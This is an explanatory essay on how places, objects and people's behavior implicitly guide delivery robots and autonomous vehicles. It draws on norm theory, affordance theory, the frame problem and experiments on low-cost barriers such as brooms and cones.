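# The built environment as an implicit specification of behavior for robots and autonomous vehicles

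## What it means for a place to tell a machine how to behave

The built environment consists of the places and fixtures that people have made or arranged, including roads, buildings, furniture, barriers and signs. It guides how people act, mostly without anyone telling them what to do. Drivers keep between painted lines, customers stand at the counter and walkers go around a row of cones. Embodied AI is AI that acts in the physical world through a body, such as a robot, a drone or a driverless car. Companies now run such machines on public streets and sidewalks, and designers count on them to pick up much of the guidance that people get from the same surroundings. Philosophy, psychology and law, as well as robotics, all bear on how far a machine can do this and how much its designers must still spell out.

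### One delivery

In an invented but ordinary trip, a delivery robot the size of a picnic cooler carries a parcel along a Florida sidewalk to a clinic. It crosses a street at a pedestrian signal. The clinic's nearest door is open, but someone has put two traffic cones in front of it. The robot could fit between them but goes around to the side entrance. Inside, five people are waiting at the front desk. The robot stops behind the last of them, moves up as they do, and leaves the parcel on a shelf by the desk where other couriers have left theirs.

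The company that operates the robot told it rather little. It supplied the clinic's address, a map of sidewalks and crossings, a top speed, rules to obey pedestrian signals and give way to people, an instruction to leave the parcel at the front desk, and an instruction to stop and call a human supervisor if it could find no way forward. The rest the robot had to gather on the spot:

- which of the lamps at the junction governed its own crossing, and whether the turning car was waiting for it;
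- that the cones closed a door that was open and that it could have driven through;
- that five people standing a meter or so apart, two of them looking at their phones, formed a line, and which end was the back;
- that parcels went on the shelf, and not on the empty chair or the floor in front of the fire exit.

Some operators do state a rule for cases like the doorway. In 2022 a Serve Robotics robot that carries meals for Uber Eats drove under police tape at a Hollywood high school. A company spokesperson told the news site Motherboard that the standard procedure was to reroute rather than cross barrier tape. To extend that rule to cones, or to a chair that a janitor has dragged across a corridor, the company needs either another rule or a machine that can work out what tape is for.

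### Specification, norm, convention and law

A specification sets out what a system should do. Explicit specification is what designers, operators or lawmakers state for the machine as rules, objectives, maps or instructions, such as the clinic's address and the top speed. Implicit specification is guidance about acceptable behavior that the machine must infer from the place and the people in it, such as the meaning of the cones.

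The word "specification" fits the second case only loosely, because the place holds only part of the information. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) reports early studies in which people named what one should do in everyday scenes, such as a board room or a jogging path. Of the norms they named, 95 percent applied to only one scene, so people do tie norms closely to places. But a picture of a library contains no instruction to be quiet. Viewers supply that from memory, so a place specifies behavior only for a reader who already knows a good deal about places of that kind.

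Malle and colleagues define a norm as an instruction to perform or not to perform an action A in a context C, provided that enough members of a community follow the instruction and demand that others in the community follow it too. This demand separates norms from widespread preferences. Many people put milk in their coffee without demanding that others do the same, but they do demand that others get in line to order. The instruction that sends the robot to the back of the clinic line is a norm. Malle and colleagues write this as 𝔻(A, C), where 𝔻 ranges from 0 for a prohibited action through 0.5 for an optional one to 1 for a required one. If A is driving straight to the desk and C is a room with people waiting, the value is presumably low but above 0, since people might wave through a courier with an urgent blood sample.

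Conventions are arbitrary in a way that norms need not be. In the philosopher David Lewis's standard analysis, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), a regularity in how a group acts in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects the others to conform, and everyone prefers general conformity as long as nearly everyone else conforms. The members must have roughly the same preferences, and there must be an alternative regularity that they would have been just as willing to follow if the others had. All of this has to be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. The side of the road people drive on is a convention, so a robot at a curb can't work out which way to look for the nearest car by reasoning about physics or safety. It has to check to its left in Florida, because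 Americans drive on the right, and to its right in London.

Lewis argued that conventions tend to become norms, because people come to expect others to conform and reproach those who don't. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that this is only a tendency, and that rational agents could in theory maintain a convention without treating it as a norm. A robot can follow a convention just by copying what people regularly do, but with a norm it also matters how strongly people insist on it, and the regularity of their behavior is by itself weak evidence of that.

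Law, finally, consists of rules that a public authority has enacted and can enforce. Under the Florida Statutes' *Personal delivery devices and mobile carriers* (2024), a delivery robot on a sidewalk or crosswalk has the rights and duties of a pedestrian, except that it must yield to pedestrians and must not unreasonably interfere with them or with traffic. It must also obey traffic and pedestrian signals. The D.C. Code's *Operation of a personal delivery device* also treats the robot like a pedestrian, except that it must yield the right-of-way to traffic. The same robot can therefore have different duties at two crosswalks with identical paint.

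A single pedestrian signal can involve all three. Its colors are a convention, Florida law requires the robot to obey them, and parents waiting at the curb with small children may well glare at anyone who crosses before the signal changes.

### The list of things not to do

The operator's instructions state a goal but do not mention the fire exit, the feet of the people in line or the potted plant by the door, and it is hard to see where a list of such things would end. AI researchers encountered a related difficulty early on and named it the frame problem.

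The frame problem began as a problem in logic. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes asked how to describe what an action changes without also writing out everything it leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of painting and moving an object. One formula gives the object's color after someone paints it, and another gives its position after someone moves it. These two formulas alone don't imply that an object painted blue is still blue after someone moves it to the garden. The programmer has to add a "frame axiom" for each such non-effect, which means almost M × N axioms for M actions and N properties. A modest world of 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need nearly 100,000. Logicians have since more or less solved this version by formalizing a default assumption that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary.

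Philosophers took up a wider version of the problem, asking how an agent can tell which consequences are relevant. Daniel Dennett illustrates it in *Cognitive Wheels* with a story about three robots. The first robot knows that its spare battery and a time bomb are on the same wagon, but when it pulls the wagon out of the room to get the battery, it brings the bomb along. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon will not change the color of the walls. The third robot can sort relevant implications from irrelevant ones, but the bomb explodes while it is still listing the ones to ignore.

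Someone deploying a robot needs to know what people want kept the same, more than what happens to stay the same. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) connects the two. Many learning agents maximize a reward function, a formula that scores states or actions, and ignore anything the formula leaves out. Designers must therefore specify what to do and also "the much larger space of what not to do". In the paper's example, Alice sends a household robot to a purple door and forgets to say that it should not break the vase on the way. Shah and colleagues point out that such requirements are easy to forget because the surroundings already satisfy them.

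Operators can also overlook how their robots will behave as a group. At the end of August 2026, a runner filmed a cluster of delivery robots clogging a Chicago sidewalk. Their operator, Coco, said that a deployment error had made several of them reroute at once as they left their station, according to ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). A rule about giving way to people does not obviously prevent this if each robot applies it separately, so someone also has to plan for the group.

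Lawmakers and designers have ways to cover cases they haven't listed. One way is to set a broad standard, such as Florida's ban on unreasonable interference. The ban covers the Chicago pile-up and countless cases like it, but whoever applies it has to judge from the scene what is unreasonable, so the explicit rule still depends on the implicit guidance it was supposed to replace. Another is to set a safe default, such as stopping and waiting when in doubt. On June 15, 2026, a DoorDash robot rolled into a police operation in Chandler, Arizona. *A DoorDash Delivery Robot Wandered Into an Active SWAT Scene* (Prada, 2026) reports that officers repeatedly ordered the robot to turn around, but it stayed until a technician took it away in a truck. DoorDash said the robot had behaved as designed by stopping and waiting, and by Prada's account it did no real harm. Still, a robot that sensibly waits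 at a locked gate should not wait inside a police cordon.

People manage all this partly because the place they are in shortens the list. Malle and colleagues suggest a similar approach for machines. Checking every possible action against every prohibition would take too much computation, so an agent should start from the few actions prescribed in its present context and ask for clarification when its goal is not among them. An older objection from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus applies here. To recognize a context, a machine must pick out the relevant features, but what counts as relevant depends on a wider context, and so on without end. Malle and colleagues describe a possible way around this, in which single features, such as a chair, someone else's phone or a person giving a speech, could each activate their own norms, and the machine could rely on the right features occurring together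 in the world. But the norms for a single feature may also depend on context, since a cone calls for a detour when it stands in a doorway but not when it sits on a hardware store's shelf.

### Four ways a place guides action

A place can guide a machine through barriers that block its way, signals it can detect, traces of what people have done there, and the behavior of people present, which the machine can observe.

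Blocking is the simplest way for a place to control a machine, since it works even if the machine understands nothing. A locked door stops a robot that has no representation of locks. But a block depends on the body it is meant to stop, and a curb that stops small wheels won't stop a pedestrian. Psychologists call what an object makes possible for a given body an affordance, and an affordance doesn't imply permission. The robot could physically pass through the clinic's open door, but it wasn't allowed to enter.

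Signals include the pedestrian light, the cones and any printed sign. The machine has to detect and interpret a signal, and it also matters who placed it and who may remove it. The Hollywood robot stayed at the corner until someone lifted the police tape. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Serve Robotics later said that a remote human operator, not the self-driving system, chose to go through. The lifted tape was also a signal, and it is not at all clear that the person lifting it had any authority over the scene. Written signals are also less common than one might expect. Malle and colleagues observe that few laws are on public display.

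Traces are things people leave behind without meaning to instruct anyone, like a path worn across a lawn or the parcels already on the clinic's shelf. Shah and colleagues develop the idea that even an intact vase can be evidence of what the people in a house care about.

People's behavior is the richest source, but it is tricky to interpret. Malle and colleagues give the example of an ice-cream stand on a hot day at the beach. Many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line follows a norm. An observer can tell the difference because people wait in much the same way but eat in all sorts of ways, because they wait even though they would rather order at once, and because anyone who cuts in gets scolded. Observation rarely reveals a prohibition that everyone obeys, because there is no violation to see. Nobody at the clinic leaves boxes in front of the fire exit,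 but a robot watching the room can't tell whether this is forbidden or nobody has ever had a reason to do it.

### The argument for relying on places

Put as an argument, the case for letting places do part of the specifying has five premises.

1. Places carry information about how to behave in them. This fails if acceptable behavior depends on something that leaves no perceptible sign there.
2. Machines can perceive and interpret that information. This fails if a machine misses the cones, or detects them and draws the wrong conclusion.
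3. The information is current and correct, and whoever posted it was entitled to. This fails if the cones are left over from yesterday's mopping, or if a prankster put them out.
4. What the information asks of people also holds for machines. This fails if a robot's body, role or legal status calls for different conduct.
5. The machine is disposed to comply. This fails if it interprets the cones correctly and drives between them anyway, because nothing in its objective gives them weight.

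Therefore designers need to state only the remainder, meaning whatever the place does not supply, such as the clinic's address.

The argument applies to each cue separately. All five premises might hold for the line at the desk while the third fails for the cones. Where any premise fails, designers have to specify the behavior themselves, have the machine ask, or keep the machine out of such places. How much is left to designers depends on the particular places and machines. In 2019, Malle and colleagues expected it to be substantial. They recommended a hybrid, in which designers install a starting set of legal, moral and social norms and the machine then revises it through instruction, observation and people's disapproval.

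The fifth premise is easy to confuse with the second, because a machine that can explain a rule seems likely to follow it. *NormAct* (2026), a benchmark for embodied agents, distinguishes between the two. Earlier tests mostly measured whether models could identify, judge or explain appropriate behavior, so they did not show whether a model would apply an unstated norm while planning an ordinary task.

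## Affordances: what objects make possible and what they make acceptable

The first of the five premises is that places carry information about how to behave in them. The best-developed theory of that information comes from the American psychologist James J. Gibson, in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of a 1979 book on visual perception. Gibson had coined the noun "affordance" in 1966 for what a thing offers an animal. The theory accounts well for how people see that they could sit on a ledge or climb a step, but it is much less clear that it explains how they know whether doing so is acceptable.

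### A relation between a place and a body

Gibson's basic example is the ground. A surface holds an animal up if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough for the animal's size and rigid enough for its weight. A physicist could measure these properties in standard units, but whether the surface affords support also depends on which animal stands on it. The surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a horse. If a supporting surface is also knee-high, it affords sitting, and knee height is lower for a child than for an adult.

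An affordance doesn't depend on what the animal wants. The Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka had argued that a postbox invites mailing only when a person has a letter to mail. Gibson answered that the postbox always affords mailing, and that a person's needs affect only whether they notice it. This is convenient for a robot, because what its body can do at a given place stays the same when its task changes.

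Gibson also claimed, more radically, that animals perceive affordances directly from structure in the light that reaches their eyes, without having to work them out from shapes and colors. Animals can still misperceive affordances. Gibson describes an adult who mistakes a closed glass door for an open doorway and walks into it, and he remarks that a little dirt on the glass would have prevented the accident. Laser scanners on robots have the same weakness because much of the beam passes through clean glass.

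In 1984 Warren, in *Perceiving affordances*, turned the relation into a number. Three experiments on stair climbing varied the height of the riser, R, with respect to the climber's leg length, L. What matters is the ratio

π = R / L

and people stop judging a step climbable once π passes a critical value. OUHSC's *Climbability* gives that value as 0.88, although the page describes the task as sitting, not climbing. A person with 90-centimeter legs would then put the limit at about 79 centimeters, and a person with 75-centimeter legs at 66. They disagree about a 70-centimeter step, and both are right. Warren predicted the boundary from a biomechanical model of the climbing body. People also prefer some risers to others, and Warren predicted the preferred height from measurements of the energy that climbing takes.

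*To afford or not to afford* (Şahin, Çakmak and colleagues, 2007) reviews this line of research and calls the ratio of one length to another a "crude simplification", though good enough for the actions in question. Older adults, for example, have lost leg strength, so leg length alone doesn't predict which steps they can climb. A street-crossing study in the same review found that whether a gap in traffic is long enough depends on how people are moving at the time as well as on their build.

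For a wheeled robot, the height of the step has to be compared with the radius of the wheel. If the robot pushes an unpowered front wheel of radius r against a step of height h, the horizontal force it needs at the axle is

F = W √(2rh − h²) / (r − h)

where W is the load on the wheel. With a 10-centimeter radius, a 2-centimeter door sill takes a push of three-quarters of the load. An 8-centimeter step takes almost five times the load, and at 10 centimeters no push is enough. Designers can move this limit with powered wheels, larger wheels or a linkage that lifts them, but every design has one.

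A drone can fly over a step, but it needs a gap wider than its rotors, with some margin for drafts, so it may not fit through an opening that a person can use easily. Gibson points out that a cloth curtain affords going through but not seeing through, while a glass wall does the reverse. A person can push the curtain aside, but it would tangle in a drone's rotors. By fitting stairs, sills and curtains to human bodies, builders unintentionally determined where each kind of robot can go.

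### Two doors

Designers got the term from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, whose 1988 book *The Psychology of Everyday Things* was later retitled *The Design of Everyday Things*. Norman defined affordances as the "perceived and actual properties of the thing" that determine how someone could use it. The word "perceived" departs from Gibson's definition, in which an affordance exists whether or not anyone notices it. McGrenere and Ho argue in *Affordances* (2000) that Norman changed Gibson's meaning both openly and tacitly, and that the original definition was ambiguous. By 1999 Norman was unhappy with how designers used the word and promised to replace it throughout the book with "perceived affordance". The 2013 edition instead added a second term, "signifier", for a perceivable cue to what someone can or should do.

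Suppose a door opens only when a person pushes it, and has a flat metal plate at hand height. The door affords opening by a push. The plate is the signifier that marks where to push, and hardly anyone tries to pull because there is nothing to grip. If someone replaces the plate with a large handle, the door still opens only by a push, but visitors pull first because the handle affords gripping and pulling.

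A robot that has learned from thousands of pictures that handles are for pulling will make the same mistake people do and pull a door that must be pushed. A person corrects the mistake in a second. The robot might report that the door is locked and leave, unless its designers have it treat pulling as a guess and try pushing when that fails.

A door's plate or handle indicates how to open it, while a "Staff only" sign indicates who may go through. All of these are signifiers, so the term covers both cues about how to do something and cues about whether to do it. A robot that is good at following the first kind may have learned nothing about the second.

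Designers can sometimes make an object's possible uses match its acceptable ones. Norman calls a constraint that prevents inappropriate behavior a forcing function, and gives the example of a car that won't start without a key, which signifies permission to drive. A badge reader on a staff door works the same way, as long as the right people hold the badges.

### Whether affordances are normative

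In *The Theory of Affordances (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 8)* (2026), a psychology blogger rereading the chapter calls affordances "slightly weird" and notes that the field still argues about what they are. One dispute is whether an affordance includes a standard of right use. If it does, a robot that perceives affordances well enough will also perceive some norms.

Costall (2012), in *Canonical affordances in context*, holds that some affordances include a standard for how an object should be used. A chair can be stood on, used to prop a door open, or burned, but it is for sitting on. Costall calls this its canonical affordance. Canonical affordances are "conventional and normative" and belong mainly to artifacts. It makes sense to speak of *the* affordance of an object only when the object has a canonical one. Costall attributes much of the confusion in the field to overlooking this special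 case or mistaking it for the general one.

Gibson's own example of a postbox is probably the best evidence for Costall's side. Gibson wrote that it affords mailing "to a letter-writing human in a community with a postal system". If the postal service closed, the box would no longer afford mailing, even though the box and people's physical ability to put letters in it would be unchanged.

*A Rich Landscape of Affordances* (Rietveld and Kiverstein, 2014) builds this dependence into the definition of affordances and argues that the concept applies to much more than walking, reaching and grasping. *Situating the Embodied Mind in the Landscape of Affordances* (Rietveld) summarizes the account by describing affordances as relations between an aspect of the environment and the abilities available in a "form of life". Wittgenstein's phrase here covers both the way a species lives and a human practice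 such as surgery. On this account, a sad friend affords comforting. *Foregrounding Sociomaterial Practice in Our Understanding of Affordances* (Van Dijk and Rietveld, 2017) adds that the social and the material are intertwined in human life. If so, there may be no purely physical layer of affordances for a robot to perceive first.

In *Are affordances normative?*, Heras-Escribano and de Pinedo (2016) deny that affordances are normative in themselves. A norm needs a criterion that makes an action correct or incorrect, and they argue that affordances have none. A banana peel fits through a postbox slot as well as a letter does. Using an affordance is right or wrong only when people judge it by their social standards in a particular situation.

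People can follow a norm without deliberating, but this doesn't show that the norm belongs to the affordance. *The normativity of affordances* (Heras-Escribano, 2019) discusses Rietveld's example of people keeping an appropriate distance from one another in an elevator or at a bus stop. They seem to see where to stand without measuring or consulting a rule, which defenders of the normative view can take as evidence that the norm is part of what people perceive. But adults also read printed words without deliberating, even though spelling is a convention they had to learn.

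The postbox is a harder case, because without the community there is no mailing to evaluate. Heras-Escribano and de Pinedo can answer that the postal system is a condition for the action, much as long enough legs are a condition for climbing, and that it doesn't settle whether a person may mail a particular letter. That answer seems right, since the box affords mailing a stolen check even though the thief has no right to mail it.

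Some writers prefer a less sharp line between what objects make possible and what they make acceptable. In a review of Heras-Escribano's book, Sepúlveda-Pedro (2021) finds it reasonable to worry that writers have drifted from Gibson's meaning, but recommends closer ties with philosophies that start from lived experience. Turner, in *Affordance as context*, distinguishes simple affordances, which fit Gibson's meaning, from complex ones, which embody history and practice.

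For someone building a robot, the two camps differ less than they seem to. Both accept that the robot can't infer the norm from the chair's dimensions and its own, and that it must also know something about the practice. It is still useful to store what is possible separately from what is acceptable. A robot that records only that a certain door is not for use can't tell whether the door is stuck or forbidden, and it would need to know which during an evacuation.

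### Things that forbid and things that hinder

Objects can also regulate behavior without words. In *Ruling without Rules*, Lorini and Moroni (2020) call an object a deontic artifact if someone made or placed it to express an obligation or a prohibition. Examples include traffic lights, stop signs, and a row of chairs that a waiter sets across the entrance to a dining room. A roundabout is also a deontic artifact, because nobody can understand what it is without understanding duties to give way.

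Adeontic artifacts influence behavior without imposing any duty. A speed bump would slow cars even without a speed limit or a highway code. Metal dividers keep people from lying down on a bench. Some public toilets have blue lighting that makes veins hard to see, to discourage people from injecting drugs.

Deontic artifacts require a machine to understand what an obligation is. Most adeontic ones rely on human bodies and discomfort. Bench dividers don't stop a drone from perching on the backrest. A speed bump slows drivers partly because the jolt is unpleasant. An empty driverless delivery van has less reason to brake, so its designers may have to program in the speed limit that the bump was meant to enforce.

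A machine can also infer too much from such objects. Dividers on a bench show only that somebody wanted to prevent sleeping there. A security robot that took them to mean sleeping was forbidden, and woke anyone asleep on the bench, might be enforcing a rule that nobody had enacted. Lorini and Moroni warn that regulation through objects is dangerous because it usually goes unnoticed, and they take no position on when it is legitimate.

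### Affordances and norms in robot software

Roboticists have had to write these ideas down precisely enough for a program to use. Şahin and colleagues start from an existing disagreement about where affordances reside. Michael Turvey had placed them in the environment, as dispositions like the solubility of salt. Thomas Stoffregen had assigned them to the animal and environment together, and Anthony Chemero had defined them as relations between features of the environment and an organism's abilities. Şahin and colleagues largely follow Chemero, but add what the action brings about. Their formula is

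(effect, (entity, behavior))

When a robot lifts a black can with its right hand, it stores a record of that one event as (lifted, (black can, lift with right hand)). After it does the same with a blue can, it can merge the two records into one about cans of any color and predict that it could lift a green one. If lifting with its left hand also works, it can merge the behaviors too, and switch hands when one is full. A further version of the formula includes the agent, so that a robot can also represent what a person or another machine could do.

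The formula has no term for permission. After one successful push, the robot would store (opened, (staff door, push)), and that record would be true. Designers could let it record "a nurse objects" as another effect of the same push. But the robot would have to trespass to learn this, and it would store the objection as just another effect, like a scratched bumper.

Tomic, Wasik and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Institutions for Mixed Human-Robot Societies*, keep permission in a separate structure. They describe a physical setting, which they call a domain, by its agents A, objects O, behaviors B, state variables and a set of affordances

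F ⊆ A × B × (O ∪ A)

which lists who can do what to which object or other agent. An institution is a separate, abstract structure:

I = ⟨Arts, Roles, Acts, Norms⟩

"Arts" here are artifacts, and each norm attaches a qualifier such as "must" or "must not" to a role, an act and an artifact or another role, as in must(TourGuide, Describe, Painting). The institution includes no particular robot or museum. A third structure, the grounding, links it to a particular setting by assigning an agent to the role of guide, a behavior to the act of describing and an object to the painting. Designers can reuse the institution in another museum, or in a university where a professor shows visitors around a laboratory, by changing only the grounding.

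Human norms are often too vague for a robot to execute. In *Towards Norm Realization in Institutions Mediating Human-Robot Societies*, Wasik, Tomic and colleagues use the example of robots that escort a group of visitors and should keep a comfortable distance from them. The norm is active only while the visitors are following the leading robot, so the researchers' program checks this first. It then surrounds each person with a simulated repulsive field whose strength depends on how near the robot is. The program treats 1.6 meters as the desirable distance for adults and 2.0 meters for children, and counts 1.0 and 1.2 meters as intrusive. Finally, it checks whether the robot stayed far enough away. Wasik and colleagues tested the framework in 30 experiments with real robots and 40 participants.

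People wrote the norms and the grounding by hand in both papers, so neither paper shows that a robot can get them from a place. The model still helps identify what a place might supply. A designer could write the norm "visitors must not enter staff areas" once for every building. Which rooms are staff areas and who is a visitor differ between buildings, but signs, uniforms and behavior often indicate both.

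### Permission that people give on the spot

People can also permit something that a norm would otherwise rule out. Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions Are the Norm*, sort the ways they do so with categories from the law of intentional torts, the civil wrongs that people commit on purpose:

- Actual consent is a person's real willingness, whether they state it or show it by holding out a glass for a refill.
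- In apparent consent the person isn't willing, but the other party reasonably believes that they are. A waiter folds the napkin of a guest who finds this odd.
- With presumed consent, the person hasn't agreed but reasonably would have. Someone pushes a child out of the path of a car.
- Constructive consent overrides an actual objection, as when a police officer makes a driver wait at the scene of an accident.
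- Reluctant consent is acceptance without enthusiasm, such as a taxi passenger's silence on a route that brings back bad memories. It may make no legal difference, but a considerate driver would look for another way.

People give much of their everyday consent implicitly, sometimes by how they arrange objects. A robot waiter can lift a plate whether or not the guest has finished. Guests signal that they have finished by placing the knife and fork a certain way, pushing the plate back or leaning away from the table. But a guest may leave the cutlery in the "finished" position by accident and then pick up the fork as the robot reaches in, and the robot has to notice that too.

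A cleaner's job sometimes determines whether they have consent to throw something away. In another of Sarathy and colleagues' cases, a hospital janitor clears a patient's room and throws out both empty takeout containers and some greeting cards. Everything belongs to the patient and is easy to throw away, but the janitor's role implies consent to remove only the containers, not the cards, which are there to cheer the patient up. Asking about the cards might itself be inappropriate, so a robot can't always resolve its uncertainty by asking. Sarathy and colleagues offer these cases as a research agenda. Designers can use the legal categories to decide what evidence to look for, but that evidence is still just as hard to detect.

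### A staff door, a bench and a fire exit

An unlocked staff door affords entry to anyone who can push it, but permission to enter depends on role. In the notation of Tomic and colleagues, F contains an entry for a nurse, a visitor and a delivery robot alike, while the institution contains must-not(Visitor, Enter, StaffRoom). A robot that can read the sign on the door can identify the norm, but may not be able to identify its own role. A hospital's own supply robot is probably staff, but it is less clear whether a courier's robot is. Since the door doesn't show which role a robot has, the operator can specify it in a one-line instruction.

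A bench is for sitting. Costall calls this kind of established use a canonical affordance, and it gives a robot reason to be careful about using the bench in any other way. But people often put shopping bags on benches, and nobody minds until someone wants to sit down. A robot with an arm could likewise rest a parcel there while it opens a gate. This is probably harmless at six in the morning, but if a man on crutches is coming toward the bench at noon, the robot should already be moving the parcel. Whether the use is acceptable depends on its timing and purpose, and the robot has to judge this from the man's approach, because the bench looks the same at both hours.

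A fire exit often has a wide bar at waist height, one of the clearest signifiers in any building, and a robot could push it open with its bumper. On most days nobody should use the door. On Malle and colleagues' scale, leaving by this door might go from near 0 (prohibited) to near 1 (required) within seconds of an alarm, with no change to the door, the sign or anyone's body. A robot that had watched the corridor for a year without an alarm might well conclude that the door should never be used. Even a robot that recognized the alarm might be wrong to leave when people do, because a machine the size of a picnic cooler could block the doorway for everyone behind it. The operator has to decide in advance whether the robot should leave last or pull over to the wall and stay there.

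## How barriers that could easily be passed convey a request

A hallway ends in two doors, and someone has laid a broom across one of them. Anyone could move the broom or duck under it, but most people take the other door. The broom is a low-cost barrier, an object that is easy to pass or move but was put there by someone to ask people to keep out. An ankle-high rope along a lawn and a plastic chair in a parking space work the same way.

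Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger (2023), in *People can use the placement of objects to infer communicative goals*, propose that people infer the request from how much effort someone put into the barrier. Someone who wanted to stop people by force would have locked the door or pushed a cabinet against it. Placing only a broom across the doorway makes sense if that person expected others to recognize the wish and go along with it. Affordances don't explain why people stop, because the doorway still affords walking through. Convention explains some cases, since people learn what cones and police tape mean, but nobody teaches them a meaning for brooms.

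### The decider and the enforcer

Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger turn this idea into a mathematical model of two people. One, the enforcer, arranges objects in the hope that the other, the decider, will take a particular door. The decider arrives after the enforcer has left and sees only the arrangement. The model has several versions of each person, and each version reasons about a simpler version of the other.

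The simplest decider treats every object as part of the terrain. For this decider, the utility of action a in scene s is

U(a) = R(a) − C(a, s)

where R is the reward for going through a door and C is the effort it takes. The probability of choosing an action is proportional to exp(U(a)/τ). When the "temperature" τ is low, the decider nearly always takes the better option, and when it is high the choice is close to random.

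A simple enforcer plans for that decider. This enforcer compares possible rearrangements of the scene and scores each one as

U(s) = R(a) · P(a | s) − C(s₀, s)

Here R(a) is what the enforcer gains if the decider does a, P(a | s) is the probability that the decider will do it, and C(s₀, s) is the effort of turning the original scene s₀ into s. Suppose the decider prefers door B by 2 points, the enforcer gains 9 if the decider takes door A, and each boulder takes 1 point of effort to place and 1 to get past. A single boulder in front of B is wasted, because the decider still prefers B. Two boulders make the doors equally attractive, so the enforcer can expect 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. With three boulders, the decider prefers A and the enforcer is left with 9 − 3 = 6. This enforcer therefore needs more boulders when the decider's preference for B is stronger.

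A more sophisticated decider wonders why the boulders are there. This decider considers the various things the enforcer might have wanted and uses Bayes' rule to weigh how well each would explain the change from s₀ to s. The result is ℓ(a), the decider's belief that the enforcer wants them to do a. The decider's utility becomes

U(a) = R(a) − C(a, s) + φ · ℓ(a)

The cooperation parameter φ (phi) is the weight the decider gives to the inferred wish. A decider with a positive φ tends to go along with the wish, and one with a negative φ tends to defy it. When φ is zero, the last term vanishes and the decider behaves exactly like the simplest decider.

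Say the decider values door B at 2 and door A at 0, getting past the broom at B costs 1, and the decider is 90 percent sure that the enforcer wants them to take A. Then

U(A) = 0 + 0.9φ

U(B) = 2 − 1 + 0.1φ

With φ = 0, door A has a utility of 0 and stepping past the broom has a utility of 1, so the decider steps past the broom. With φ = 10, the utilities are 9 and 2, so the decider takes door A. The choice switches at φ = 1.25. The broom is equally easy to pass at every value of φ, and the decider is equally sure what it means.

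In the last version, the enforcer expects this second kind of decider. One boulder is now enough, so the enforcer keeps 9 − 1 = 8 instead of 6. In the simulations, this enforcer placed a single object in front of door B even when the decider strongly preferred that door. Barriers that are easy to pass therefore save work, but only where the people who place them can count on strangers to cooperate.

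### What people infer from boulders, plants and hats

Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger first tested whether the model matches how people reason. They showed 27 maps of fruit farms to 80 people in the United States. On each map, a farmer who didn't mind hikers taking pears had put one to three boulders in front of the pomegranates. Half the participants learned that hikers would mistake the boulders for natural obstacles, and the other half learned that hikers would know the farmer had put them there. Participants then judged how much the farmer expected hikers to like pomegranates. The second group also judged how cooperative the farmer expected hikers to be.

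If hikers took the boulders for natural, participants inferred from a single boulder that the farmer expected little interest in the pomegranates. If hikers knew the boulders had been placed deliberately, a single boulder could also mean that the farmer expected more interest, because the farmer might be trusting hikers to treat it as a request and comply. Three boulders suggested that the farmer expected hikers to be both keen and uncooperative. Participants' judgments correlated with the model's predictions at r = 0.97, and at r = 0.98 in a replication.

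The correlation fell to 0.29 when the researchers removed the hikers' effort from the model, but only to 0.91 when they removed the farmer's. People seem to attend mostly to how much an object is in their own way. A robot can't recognize an easily passed barrier from its own effort, because a rope at shin height stops small wheels completely and takes a drone no effort to pass. It has to estimate the effort for the people the rope was meant for.

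The researchers told participants in the farm experiment that the boulders were deliberate, so the experiment shows that people can reason this way when someone sets the problem up for them. The later experiments used photographs of doors and everyday objects with no fixed meaning as signals, such as a plant, a hat, a pile of books and a fishbowl hanging from a door frame. In one experiment, 80 people saw the same object standing in one doorway and beside another. When asked at which door someone was trying to tell them something, 72.5 percent chose the door with the object in the way.

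Other participants judged whether they should use a door or avoid it. The table gives the share who inferred that they should stay out.

| Objects and participants | Object in the doorway | Object beside the door |
|---|---|---|
| No fixed meaning, 160 people in the United States | 87.5% | 60% |
| No fixed meaning, 133 Tsimane' adults | 86% | 30% |
| Cone, construction tape or stanchion, 60 people in the United States | 100% | 93% |

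The 60 percent is not reliably different from chance. The Tsimane' are a farming and foraging people of the Bolivian Amazon, so their answers make it less likely that the inference is a habit learned from growing up around office buildings. They knew the objects, however, and Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger leave open whether the result would hold for completely unfamiliar ones. The position of cones and tape hardly mattered, presumably because people remembered what these objects mean instead of inferring it. A robot that recognizes cones may therefore handle them well but fail to interpret a plant in a doorway.

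People can learn a new meaning for an object from one encounter. In the last experiment, 160 people saw an object blocking a door and said what they thought it meant, and the researchers told them they were right whatever they had answered. They then saw an unblocked door with a picture on it. If the picture showed the same object, 67.5 percent inferred that they should avoid the door, compared with 44 percent if it showed a different one. People outside a laboratory rarely get such clear confirmation. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) suggest that people store the meaning as a simple association and skip the reasoning next time. A robot could save computation in the same way, but it would also store any wrong meanings it had inferred.

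Saying what an object means, as all these participants did, is easier than giving up a shortcut. In the Dutch city of Groningen, Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008), in *The Spreading of Disorder*, closed a shortcut to a car park with a temporary fence but left a narrow gap. One sign stated that there was no way through, and another prohibited locking bicycles to the fence. According to Isegoria's *The “broken windows” theory of crime is correct*, a blog post about the research, 27 percent of people stepped through the gap when four bicycles were nearby but not locked to the fence, and 82 percent did when the bicycles were locked to it. *Broken windows, mediocre methods, and substandard statistics* (2014) criticizes the design and analysis of Keizer and colleagues' experiments, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Still, a robot that learned what a fence means by counting how many people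 walk through it could reach opposite conclusions on different days.

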